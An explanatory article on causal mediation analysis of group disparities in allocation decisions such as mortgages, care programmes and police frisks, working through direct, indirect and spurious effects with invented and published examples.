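# Causal mediation analysis of discrimination in allocation decisions: direct effects, indirect effects and the unexplained residual

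## Why a gap between groups is split into direct and indirect parts

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a measured intermediate factor and how much does not. In studies of discrimination, the cause is a characteristic such as race or sex. The effect is an allocation decision, in which a person or an algorithm decides who receives a limited good, such as a transplant listing, a loan or a programme place. Analysts use the method when two groups receive the good at different rates and a regulator, a court or sometimes the institution itself wants to know why.

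US mortgage lending makes a good first case, because federal law obliges all but the smallest lenders to disclose what they did with each application. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, went through those records and found that in 2024 lenders turned down 27.2% of Black applicants for a home-purchase loan, against 12.1% of White applicants. With roughly 300,000 Black and 1.9 million White applications in the count, chance is not a serious explanation. Beyond that, the two percentages settle very little. Here are three invented lenders, each of which refuses 27% of its Black applicants and 12% of its White ones:

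- A lender where both groups bring equally good files, and the loan officers refuse more of the Black applicants anyway.
- A lender that looks only at credit scores. It refuses 52% of applicants with low scores and 2% of those with high scores. Half of its Black applicants have low scores and a fifth of its White applicants do, and suppose that this difference is itself a result of race, through lower pay, say, or through parents whom banks had refused.
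- A lender that looks only at age (a practice with legal problems of its own). It refuses 52% of applicants under 30 and 2% of the rest. Half of its Black applicants are under 30 and a fifth of its White applicants are. Nobody's age depends on their race; the local Black population just happens to be younger.

The arithmetic is identical for the credit-score lender and the age lender. Renaming the column "low score" to "under 30" would turn the credit-score lender's spreadsheet into the age lender's. The two cases differ in how people came to have the values in that column, which cannot be determined from the spreadsheet.

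### The basic terms

In this example, race is the protected attribute, the characteristic whose influence is being studied. It is usually written A, with A = 1 for the group thought to be disadvantaged (here Black applicants) and A = 0 for the reference group. Y is the decision, here whether the lender refuses the loan.

A mediator, M, is a factor that the protected attribute may influence and that in turn influences the decision. Credit score is a mediator at the credit-score lender. A confounder, C, is a factor that influences, or shares a cause with, each of two variables being compared, and so creates an association between them that is not an effect of one on the other. Age is a confounder at the age lender. It is associated with race in the local population because of past migration and birth rates, and it influences the decision, but changing a person's race would not change their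 age.

A causal diagram shows such a story with an arrow from each cause to whatever it influences. For the lender whose officers refuse people because of their race, the diagram is A → Y, which is the direct route. For the credit-score lender, it is A → M → Y, the route through a mediator. For the age lender, it is A ← C → Y, in which no chain of arrows leads from race to the decision.

A potential outcome is the decision a person would have received under a given value of the attribute. For example, if the credit-score lender refuses a Black applicant with a low score, the refusal is one potential outcome. The other is the decision the same person would have received as a White applicant, after everything else that would have gone differently, which might include a better score and a loan. Nobody observes both. The effect of race is the difference between the two potential outcomes for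 the same people, whereas a gap is a difference between groups of different people, so the two can differ widely. At the age lender, the gap is 15 points and the effect of race is zero.

A group can also be treated worse without any gap appearing. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) retells an old example about a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, so the pill reduces that risk by preventing pregnancies. Clot rates might therefore barely differ between women who take the pill and women who don't, even if the pill itself causes clots. Similarly, a lender with no gap between groups could be treating one group worse if that group's applications were stronger.

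### Real lenders mix the routes

All of these routes can operate at the same lender, so a natural next step is to compare applicants who are alike in some respects and see how much of the gap remains. In the sample that Garcia and Garriga used for their regressions, the Black-White gap was 14.6 percentage points. Among applicants with similar incomes and loan amounts, it was 12.3 points. When they also matched the type of loan, the gap rose to 13.9 points. When they compared only people who had applied to the same lender, it fell to 7.8 points.

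Black applicants apply more often to lenders with higher refusal rates for everyone. The regression in the last step gives the same result whether the choice of lender is a mediator or a confounder. It is a mediator if race influences where people apply, because of where branches open or who gets the advertising, and a confounder if race and the choice of lender merely share a cause.

The remaining 7.8 points may include more than the direct route. The public records contain no credit scores, so any effect that runs from race through credit score to the decision is still part of that figure. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of the data for 2018 and 2019, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting software that is not allowed to use race. Credit scores were on average more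 than 40 points lower for Black applicants. With the scores and recommendations in the comparison, a gap of about 2 points remained between Black and White applicants. The extra variables probably account for much of the drop from about 8 points to 2, but not all of it, because the two studies cover different years and somewhat different sets of applications.

Garcia and Garriga found that among 2024 applicants whom the software had approved, lenders still refused 14.0% of the Black applicants and 5.3% of the White ones, so the software's recommendation does not explain the whole gap. Lenders may have overridden the software in a biased way, or they may have applied stricter credit standards of their own to everyone. Garcia and Garriga leave that question open because public data cannot settle it.

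Finding a mediator does not rule out discrimination either. Bhutta and colleagues examine only how lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors, and they state that the differences in risk may result partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. A credit score can therefore explain how a gap in lending decisions arises and still reflect injustice outside lending.

### From "explained" gaps to causal effects

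Splitting gaps into parts is older than the causal terms for those parts. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published a way to divide the difference between two groups' rates into components. For example, if population A has a higher death rate than population B but also has more old people, her method separates how much of the difference comes from the age mix and how much comes from higher death rates at each age.

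Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace what came after. In 1973 two economists, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, each published a similar split for wages. Neither knew of Kitagawa's paper. They used regression, which can handle many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as years of experience. One part of the wage gap comes from differences in the workers' characteristics, and economists now call it "explained". The other part comes from differences in what the same characteristics earn in each group, and it goes by the name "unexplained". Many recent papers run the three names together as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska object that the two methods coincide only under narrow conditions: a yes-or-no outcome, characteristics that all come in categories, and a plain linear regression. (Most allocation decisions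 meet at least the yes-or-no condition.)

Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, took the second, unexplained part as an estimate of discrimination. That reading has lasted, but the mortgage data give a good reason to distrust it. Garcia and Garriga ran the same kind of decomposition on the 14.6-point gap three times. The explained share was 30.7% with income and loan amount as the characteristics, fell to 17.8% when they added loan type, and rose to 41.1% when they also added the ratio of debt payments to income. The lenders' conduct was the same in all three runs, so these changes came only from the choice of characteristics. Garcia and Garriga call the exercise descriptive and say the unexplained part may include differences in credit scores, liquid wealth and job stability, as well as unequal treatment.

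The older method also cannot distinguish the credit-score lender from the age lender. It would report both gaps as fully explained, because the two groups fare equally well within each score band or age band. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a 2026 study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, explains why. Mediation analysis assumes a causal ordering, in which the mediator lies on the pathway from social position to outcome, while the Oaxaca-Blinder split assumes none. This makes the split easier to defend as arithmetic but much harder to use as evidence about causes.

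The causal definitions came from work on disease. At the time, researchers most commonly estimated the direct effect of an exposure by adjusting for the intermediate variable and taking the effect that remained. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that this method can give a biased answer even when the exposure is randomised. A crossover trial, in which each subject spends one period with the exposure and one without, also cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Discrimination researchers cannot randomise an applicant's race, so any split of a real gap rests on assumptions that they cannot fully check against the lender's files.

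Pearl gave both effects general definitions that do not require a linear model, using sex discrimination in hiring as one of his motivating examples. He started from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court held that the question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl's direct effect is how the hiring decision would change if the applicant's sex were different but every other attribute kept the value it would have had without that change. The indirect effect is how the decision would change if the applicant's sex stayed the same but their qualifications were those they would have had as a member of the other sex.

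Pearl described a practical use for the indirect effect. Suppose a law bars employers from asking about applicants' sex, and they have no other way to find out. Any remaining difference in hiring rates must then arise through qualifications and similar factors. To predict the size of that difference, a policymaker needs to estimate the indirect effect from data that predate the law.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, applied these tools to automated decisions about loans, hiring and prison, and found a limitation. In their example, a rejected applicant sues a company for religious discrimination. The company hires purely on education, but in this imagined society education makes people less religious, so the company hires believers and non-believers at very different rates. An expert witness computes the total, direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring,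 along with several other measures, and all of them are zero. Mediation analysis only divides up the effect of the attribute, so when there is no effect, as with the age lender, it can't explain the large disparity that the court wants explained. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore derived a formula that splits the whole observed gap into a direct part, an indirect part and a part due to confounding, which they call spurious.

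They describe all three parts as kinds of discrimination. That seems a stretch for a firm that hires on education alone, though less so where the common cause is itself the product of unfair treatment. They also identify the arrow from attribute to decision with "direct discrimination", which can lead readers to confuse a statistical quantity with a legal term for a way of treating people. The size of a direct effect depends on which mediators the analyst has measured. A lender whose staff and software never learn an applicant's race can therefore show a large direct effect in records that leave out credit scores. A lender that adopts a requirement in order to keep Black applicants out can show a direct effect of zero if the data include that requirement as a mediator.

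## Defining the total, direct and indirect effects

"Direct effect" has several definitions, and on the same records they can give figures as far apart as 5 points and 15. An invented example with round numbers shows where the differences come from. A hospital runs a programme of extra nursing care for people with chronic illnesses. It has fewer places than applicants, so staff approve some applications and refuse the rest. Applicants belong either to group 0, the reference group, or to group 1, the group thought to be disadvantaged. The mediator M is the level of need recorded in the applicant's file, high or low. Y is 1 when staff approve the application, so a negative effect is bad for group 1. (In the mortgage figures Y was a refusal, and the signs ran the other way.)

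| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants with high recorded need | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate at high need | 70% | 55% |
| Approval rate at low need | 30% | 25% |
| Approval rate overall | 54% | 37% |

The other rates give overall rates of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% for group 0 and 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 25% = 37% for group 1. We assume that nothing confounds these comparisons, so that each group's rates show what would have happened to the other group's members in its place. With real records, that assumption needs a lot of justification.

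### The total effect and the controlled direct effect

The total effect is the average change in the decision if the attribute changed and everything downstream of it followed:

TE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The total effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are an applicant's potential outcomes as a member of group 1 and of group 0, and E is the average over all applicants. In the example, the total effect is 37% − 54% = −17 percentage points. It measures how much group membership disadvantages applicants through all routes combined.

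The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the attribute while the mediator stays at one chosen value m for everyone:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

There is one such effect for each value of the mediator. At high need it is 55% − 70% = −15 points, and at low need it is 25% − 30% = −5 points. Pearl calls these effects prescriptive because they suit a policy that would fix the mediator. For example, a hospital about to close the programme to low-need applicants would use the −15-point effect. The teaching notes *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* say that the controlled effect makes most sense where it is reasonable for everyone to have the same level of the mediator.

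The controlled direct effect does not help split the total effect. Subtracting a controlled direct effect of −15 from the total effect of −17 leaves −2, and subtracting one of −5 leaves −12, but neither remainder is the indirect effect through recorded need.

### The natural direct and indirect effects

To split the total, Pearl let the mediator vary from person to person. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the attribute while each person's mediator stays at the value it would have had under the reference group:

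NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

M(0) is the need that the person's file would show if they belonged to group 0. Y(1, M(0)) is the decision that staff would make about a member of group 1 whose file showed that level of need. Its average is group 1's approval rates weighted by group 0's mix of need, which gives 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 25% = 43%. The natural direct effect is 43% − 54% = −11 points.

Without confounding, the same number comes from a sum over the levels of need:

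NDE = Σ (E[Y | A=1, M=m] − E[Y | A=0, M=m]) × P(M=m | A=0)

The term in brackets is the controlled direct effect at each level, and the weights are group 0's shares, so the sum is 0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × (−5) = −11. In the care programme, group 0 would lose this amount if staff handled its files the way they handle group 1's.

The natural indirect effect is the effect of letting only the mediator change:

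NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The indirect effect is 37% − 43% = −6 points. It measures how much the difference in recorded need lowers the chance of an allocation for people whom staff already treat as members of group 1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of −17 points. With these definitions they always add up to the total, because Y(1, M(0)) is added in one and subtracted in the other, so it cancels.

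### The same records in the other direction

That calculation changed the approval rates first and then the need, but the data don't require this order. The table below gives the overall approval rate for each combination.

| | With group 0's recorded need | With group 1's recorded need |
|---|---|---|
| With group 0's approval rates | 54% | 46% |
| With group 1's approval rates | 43% | 37% |

Going from 54% to 37% through the bottom left cell gives a direct effect of −11 percentage points and an indirect effect of −6. Going through the top right cell gives an indirect effect of 46% − 54% = −8 points and a direct effect of 37% − 46% = −9. The direct effect is 65% of the total on the first path and 53% on the second, although the hospital's decisions and the files are the same in both.

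The two orders give different answers because the attribute and the mediator interact, meaning that the effect of the attribute depends on the level of the mediator. Belonging to group 1 lowers the outcome by 15 points at high need but only 5 at low need. The average reduction is therefore larger in a population where 60% have high need than in one where 40% do. If the reduction were 10 points at both levels, both orders would give the same answer.

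Interaction also explains why papers can report different indirect effects for the same data. Pearl defines the indirect effect from the reference group's side, as E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))], which is −8 here. Adding his direct effect of −11 gives −19, two points larger in size than the total effect of −17, because the worse approval rates and the lower recorded need partly remove the same approvals. In Pearl's theorem, the total effect therefore equals the direct effect of the change from group 0 to group 1 minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The reverse indirect effect is +6, and −11 − 6 = −17. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (Khan, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) uses the version in which the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, as do the definitions above. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which indirect effect each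 one reports.

The right direction depends on whose situation is in question. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, calls the effect "sufficient" when the mediator is at its starting value and "necessary" when it is at its changed value, and illustrates both with the birth-control pill and blood clots. The sufficient effect matters to a woman who does not take the pill and wonders what it would do to her, while the necessary effect matters to a woman who takes it and wonders what would have happened if she had not.

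By the same reasoning, a complaint from group 1 is about the −9. Out of 1,000 applicants from group 1, staff approve 370. If they had applied group 0's approval rates to the same files, they would have approved 460, so the group lost 90 places because of the difference in approval rates. The −11, usually called the natural direct effect in the literature, is what group 0 would lose by being treated like group 1, which is not the subject of the complaint.

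### The same choice in the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder split

Economists who decompose wage gaps have long faced this choice under another name. Suppose an analyst runs a separate regression of approval on high need in each group. In group 0, the predicted approval rate is 30%, plus 40 percentage points if need is high. In group 1, it is 25%, plus 30 percentage points if need is high. The share of people with high need differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, and the analyst must choose which group's coefficient to multiply that difference by.

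- With group 0's coefficient, the explained part is −0.2 × 40 = −8 points and the unexplained part is −9.
- With group 1's coefficient, the explained part is −0.2 × 30 = −6 points and the unexplained part is −11.

These numbers match the two pairs from the mediation analysis because there is one yes-or-no mediator and no confounding. The labels are swapped, though, which can easily cause mistakes. The natural direct effect with group 0 as the reference keeps group 0's *need*, and it matches the split that uses group 1's *coefficients*. Two analysts can therefore both report using group 0 as the reference, with one getting −11 and the other −9.

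### Why the parts are not separate contributions

Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that the direct and indirect effects each describe what would happen if a particular change in the attribute travelled along some paths and not others. They do not divide the total into independent contributions from two paths, so it is a misreading to report that 65% of the disparity "is due to" the direct route. A change from Black to White and a change from White to Black have different effects, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous until the change is specified. In the care programme, how much harm the direct route does depends on the level of need in the files, which the indirect route alters.

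*Causal Mediation*, a 2025 preprint, goes further and argues that researchers should stop thinking of mediation as decomposition. Outside linear models there is no unique way to divide a total effect, so the research question should determine which effect to estimate. This argument seems right about percentages, but the lack of a unique division is less of a problem for the effects themselves, because an analyst can report both directions. Here, both show a direct effect against group 1, of 9 or 11 points, and a reader who knows both figures will not give much weight to the difference between 53% and 65%.

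The direct effect includes any route that the analyst has not measured, as with the missing credit scores in the mortgage data. If the hospital's staff also consider how far away an applicant lives, and group membership influences where people live, then that influence is part of the direct effect of −11.

### Ratios instead of differences

When the decision is yes or no, an analyst may divide rates instead of subtracting them. Khan and colleagues give the corresponding split, in which the two parts multiply:

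E[Y(1)] / E[Y(0)] = (E[Y(1, M(0))] / E[Y(0)]) × (E[Y(1)] / E[Y(1, M(0))])

The first factor on the right is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. A ratio of 1 means no effect. In the care programme the total effect is 37/54 = 0.69, so an applicant from group 1 has 69% of the chance of an applicant from group 0. The direct effect is 43/54 = 0.80 and the indirect effect is 37/43 = 0.86. The effects now multiply and no longer add, so reductions of 20% and 14% combine to a reduction of 31%, not 34%.

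On this scale, most of the interaction disappears. Group 1's approval rate is 0.79 times group 0's at high need and 0.83 times at low need, whereas the differences were 15 and 5 points. The direct effect is therefore 0.80 in either direction. If we count refusals instead of approvals, the ratio is 45/30 = 1.50 at high need and 75/70 = 1.07 at low need, and the direct effect is 1.24 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. So whether the two routes "interact" depends partly on the analyst's choice of scale, and a study that reports only a ratio should state which outcome it counted.

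### Interventional effects

The natural effects rely on M(0) for each individual. For a member of group 1, that is the need their file would have shown had they belonged to group 0, and nobody can observe it. Interventional effects replace this personal value with a random draw. Let G(0) be a draw from the distribution that the mediator would have under group 0, usually among people with the same measured background characteristics, and let G(1) be the same for group 1. Then:

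- The interventional direct effect is E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))].
- The interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))].

These effects suit questions about changing a distribution. A health researcher might ask how many of the excess strokes among minority patients would not occur if doctors prescribed them the anticoagulant warfarin at the same rates as they prescribe it to White patients. Answering this does not require knowing which patients would have received the drug.

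In the care programme, the interventional effects are −11 and −6, the same as the natural ones, because the calculation uses only each group's shares of high and low need. The two kinds can differ when something unmeasured affects both a person's mediator and how that person responds. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The patient's natural direct effect is zero because aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin.

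Now suppose, going beyond Pearl's case, that half of all patients are like this one, while the other half take aspirin with or without the drug and never recover. The natural direct effect is zero for everybody. Without the drug, half of the patients take aspirin, so a random draw gives aspirin to half of each type. Half of the patients who can benefit from the drug then have the aspirin they need. They are a quarter of all patients, so the interventional direct effect is 25 percentage points.

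Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The natural effect comes closer to describing how one person's decision came about. The interventional effect is the predicted result of a redistribution, and its direct and indirect versions may not add up exactly to the ordinary total effect.

### Path-specific effects

With several mediators, there are more than two routes. Suppose that group membership influences how often people have visited a doctor (V), that doctors record more need for frequent visitors, and that the hospital's staff also look at the visits themselves. There are now four routes from the attribute to the decision:

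- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- A → V → Y
- A → V → M → Y

A path-specific effect is the effect carried by one chosen set of these routes. To define it, Pearl lets the changed attribute act along the chosen routes and keeps the reference value on all the others. The effect of everything that passes through visits, for instance, is

E[Y(0, V(1), M(0, V(1)))] − E[Y(0)]

The path-specific effect through visit history is how much the approval rate would change if people had the visit histories they would have had in group 1, while doctors and staff otherwise treated them as members of group 0. With a single mediator, the natural direct and indirect effects are the two simplest path-specific effects.

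Isolating the effect along A → V → M → Y without A → V → Y requires the same person to have one visit history when the doctor records their need and a different one when the staff read the file. Pearl noted that such an effect cannot be estimated from data, even if there are no hidden common causes. Khan and colleagues therefore consider only sets of routes in which each arrow leaving the attribute uses a single value of it.

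Path-specific effects let an analyst treat some indirect routes as objectionable and others as acceptable. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) defines direct discrimination as the effect along the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and indirect discrimination as the effect along indirect routes that contain a "redlining" attribute, such as a postcode that stands in for race. It treats the other indirect routes as explainable.

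Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use the opposite list, in which the user names the variables that may legitimately transmit a difference. Their method removes chosen effects of sex or race from profiles that a language model writes. If education is on the list, the method leaves the effects along sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary unchanged. It can still remove the effect along sex → employment → salary, because that route bypasses education.

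The effects for separate mediators generally do not sum to the total effect. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines five path-specific effects of race on health spending, one direct and one for each of four mediators, and notes that they overlap and do not sum to the total. A sequential split, which switches the mediators over one after another, does sum to the total. But if the mediators interact, each one's share depends on the order in which they are switched, just as the direct share in the care programme depended on whether need or approval rates changed first.

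### Adding the confounded part of the gap

The definitions so far divide an effect of the attribute. A regulator usually starts from an observed gap in decisions between groups, which equals that effect only if there is no confounding. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) aim to connect an observed disparity to all the mechanisms that may have produced it. They use a template called the standard fairness model, which Zhang and Bareinboim introduced earlier. It classifies each variable as the protected attribute, a confounder, a mediator or the decision.

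The analyst does not have to work out how the confounders influence one another or how the mediators are ordered, but the template assumes that no hidden common causes link the boxes.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* examines software used in the courts of Broward County, Florida, to predict whether people would reoffend. The software classified non-White people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than White people. The paper treats age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. The 9-point gap may include a direct part, an indirect part through the mediators and a part that comes from differences in age and gender.

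The third part is the spurious effect. One way to define it is

SE = E[Y(0) | A=1] − E[Y(0) | A=0]

The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone in both had the reference value of the attribute. This difference must come from what the groups were like beforehand. The rest of the gap is the effect of the attribute on group 1's own members, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A=1], which splits into a direct and an indirect part as before. Zhang and Bareinboim proved that this three-way split holds whatever the shape of the relationships between the variables, provided that the direct and indirect parts refer to opposite changes of the attribute, as in Pearl's theorem. The analyst can take all three parts in the same direction and add them only in linear models.

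For the age lender in the mortgage examples, the spurious effect accounts for the entire 15-point gap. To calculate it, we multiply the refusal rate for each age group by the difference between the two groups' shares of applicants of that age, then add the results: 52% × (0.5 − 0.2) + 2% × (0.5 − 0.8) = 15 points. For the credit-score lender, the same calculation gives the indirect effect, because credit score is a mediator. In the care programme, the spurious effect is zero by assumption.

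Confounders matter for the direct effect too, because an average over everyone can hide opposite effects in different subgroups. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a startup that favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half of all applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of gender is zero, even though gender affects hiring at every age. But the women who apply are younger on average than the men, so the direct effect among women is not zero. They are between 3 and 4 points less likely to be hired than if they had been men.

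Weinberger asks whether discrimination is a matter of the causal path or of the effect along it. This startup did not discriminate if what matters is the effect averaged over all applicants. If the path is what matters, young women and older men both have grounds for complaint, and an analyst would have to estimate the direct effect separately by age to detect the discrimination.

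## Choosing the mediators and judging whether each is legitimate

Suppose again that the hospital's staff also consider how far away an applicant lives, so that the direct effect includes the influence of distance. If the analyst adds distance as a second mediator, that part of the gap moves from the direct effect to the indirect effect, even though the staff's decisions haven't changed.

The choice of mediators is partly a moral choice, even when it looks technical. Many readers take the direct effect to be the suspicious part of a gap and the indirect effect to be the innocent part, so for them, adding distance to the list of mediators amounts to judging that distance is a fair reason to refuse someone a nurse. An analyst may find from the records that distance accounts for, say, 3 points of the gap, but can't learn from them whether a care programme ought to ration places by distance.

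### Three questions about each factor

It helps to sort the factors before running any regressions, because an analyst who has seen the results can pick the list that gives the preferred answer. Three questions do most of the work:

1. Does the protected attribute influence the factor?
2. Does the factor matter for the purpose of the allocation?
3. Do the records measure it equally well in both groups?

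If the answer to the first question is no, the factor can't be a mediator. It may be a confounder, like age at the age lender. The question can be hard to answer. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict diseases from patient records and sorted the variables with the standard fairness model. They classed the number of visits a patient makes each year as a confounder, partly because it is a proxy for social conditions missing from the records. But they also describe unequal access to healthcare as a source of bias. If race influences how often people see a doctor, then the number of visits is a mediator, and treating it as a confounder wrongly counts the harm from unequal access in the spurious part of the gap.

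The second question requires a statement of what the allocation is for. A programme of extra nursing exists to help ill people, so illness is relevant, and distance is relevant only if nurses can't reach some homes. The third question is about accuracy. Pulse oximeters, for instance, overstate blood oxygen more often in patients with darker skin. (Random error that is equal in both groups also distorts the split, but in a different way.)

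Here is how four factors might come out in the care programme:

| Factor | Does group membership influence it? | Is it relevant to nursing need? | Do the records measure it equally well? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Yes | Yes | Confounder |
| Results of an examination that every applicant has | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the instruments work equally well | Mediator |
| Diagnoses in the file | Yes | Yes | No, if one group sees doctors less | Tainted mediator; look for a better measure |
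| Distance from the hospital | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Separate route for the hospital to justify |

Where the data allow it, reporting the route through distance as its own path-specific effect seems better than leaving distance out of the mediators. Leaving it out would count that route as part of the direct effect. This would prevent analysts from using distance to excuse the gap, but it would also suggest that staff react to group membership itself when they may be reacting to a postcode.

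A factor can get a yes on all three questions and still reflect injustice, as a credit score can. If group 1 is sicker because of bad housing, the hospital is responding correctly to a difference in health that should not exist.

### Irrelevant factors and included-variable bias

Included-variable bias arises when a regression adjusts for a variable that should not affect the decision. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Goel and colleagues, 2018) examines this error, which is the opposite of the more familiar one of omitting an important variable. Its main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court decision about an employer that required high-school diplomas for jobs where a diploma did not predict performance. The requirement excluded Black applicants more often than White ones. A regression that adjusts for diplomas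 would find little disparity, because it compares diploma holders only with other diploma holders.

Jung and colleagues examined this problem in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for White people. After adjustment for nearly everything that officers had recorded before the frisk, the odds ratio fell to about 1.2. But the recorded reasons included "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some races than others. These records were also a poor guide to whether the person had a weapon.

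Their alternative is to adjust only for the risk that a person is carrying a weapon, since finding weapons is the purpose of a frisk. They estimated this risk for each kind of person from the frisks in 2008 and 2009, then applied the estimates to the stops in 2010 and 2011. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as White pedestrians with the same estimated risk. This ratio is higher than the raw 1.7 because the White people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon, at 2.7%, against 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

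Police may have good reasons to frisk more in some places. When the researchers also adjusted for precinct and type of location, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians and stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians. They warn that such adjustments can reintroduce included-variable bias, since location is only loosely related to the purpose of a frisk.

They also simulated 10 million stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances and never on race. The regression with all the controls correctly found almost no difference between the races. Yet among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic ones, because the simulated officers gave weight to circumstances that had little to do with weapons.

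This method does not replace an estimate of a direct effect, and Jung and colleagues stress that they are not estimating the causal effect of race. It also requires the decision to have a measurable purpose. Finding weapons is a fairly clear one, but a university that wants an interesting class would struggle to define that goal in measurable terms.

### Tainted mediators: when the records miss more need in one group

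A tainted mediator is one whose recorded value already reflects unfair treatment or biased measurement. The care programme, with new numbers, illustrates how this affects the analysis. Half of the applicants in each group need the extra nursing. Doctors have recorded this need for 90% of those who have it in group 0 but only 60% in group 1, and they never record need where there is none. The hospital's staff see only the file, and in both groups they approve 80% of applicants with recorded need and 20% of the others.

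| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who need the care | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants with recorded need | 45% | 30% |
| Approval rate overall | 47% | 38% |
| Approval rate among those who need the care | 74% | 56% |

With recorded need as the mediator, the natural direct effect is zero because staff treat identical files identically, so the whole gap of −9 percentage points is indirect. But among people who need a nurse, those in group 0 have a 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% chance of a place, and those in group 1 have a 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% chance. Out of every 100 people in group 1 who need a nurse, 18 go without a place they would have had with group 0's doctors.

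Now suppose the analyst could measure true need and used it as the mediator instead. True need is the same in both groups, so the indirect effect is zero. The direct effect is half of −18, or −9 points, because people without need have a 20% chance in either group. The entire gap, which was indirect before, is now direct. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the first holds the file constant and the second holds the person's condition constant.

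A large indirect effect does not prove unfairness either. Suppose only a third of the applicants in group 1 need care and doctors record 90% of the need in both groups. Recorded need is then 45% and 30%, as before. The overall approval rates are again 47% and 38%, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is −9. But in both groups, applicants who need care now have a 74% chance of a place. The hospital's records are identical in the two cases, so nobody can determine from them which case is real. Somebody would have to examine a sample of applicants from each group, including those with nothing in their files.

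Economists have begun to build this distinction into their definitions. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, note that their field often measures discrimination only by the direct effect of group identity. They divide total discrimination into this direct part and systemic discrimination, which is the indirect contribution of discrimination in other decisions. In the care programme with unequal recording, people with the same need face a total difference of 18 points, none of it direct. If the unequal recording comes from discrimination by doctors, the whole difference is systemic. The 2022 version of the paper gives the example of an employer who applies the same rule on criminal records to everyone. If the police have discriminated, equally qualified applicants have different records, and the race-neutral rule carries that difference into hiring.

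The split depends on what counts as equally qualified. Bohren and colleagues trace systemic discrimination to two sources. One is unequal signals, as with the files that miss more of group 1's need. The other is unequal opportunities to develop skills, which create real differences in skill later. An analyst who compares workers with the same skills today will miss discrimination that kept some of them from training, so the analyst has to compare people who were alike before some of them lost the opportunity. This discrimination can build up. In field experiments, Bohren and colleagues found more racial discrimination against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for them to get the experience that later employers reward.

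### Healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known real case of a tainted mediator closely resembles the invented one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that helped a large US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software did not use race. They had the software's scores and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The programme automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3%, and doctors considered some of the others.

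The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the software scored patients by their predicted healthcare costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for both races, but Black patients generated roughly $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care was a likely reason. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores, on average, than White patients with the same level of need.

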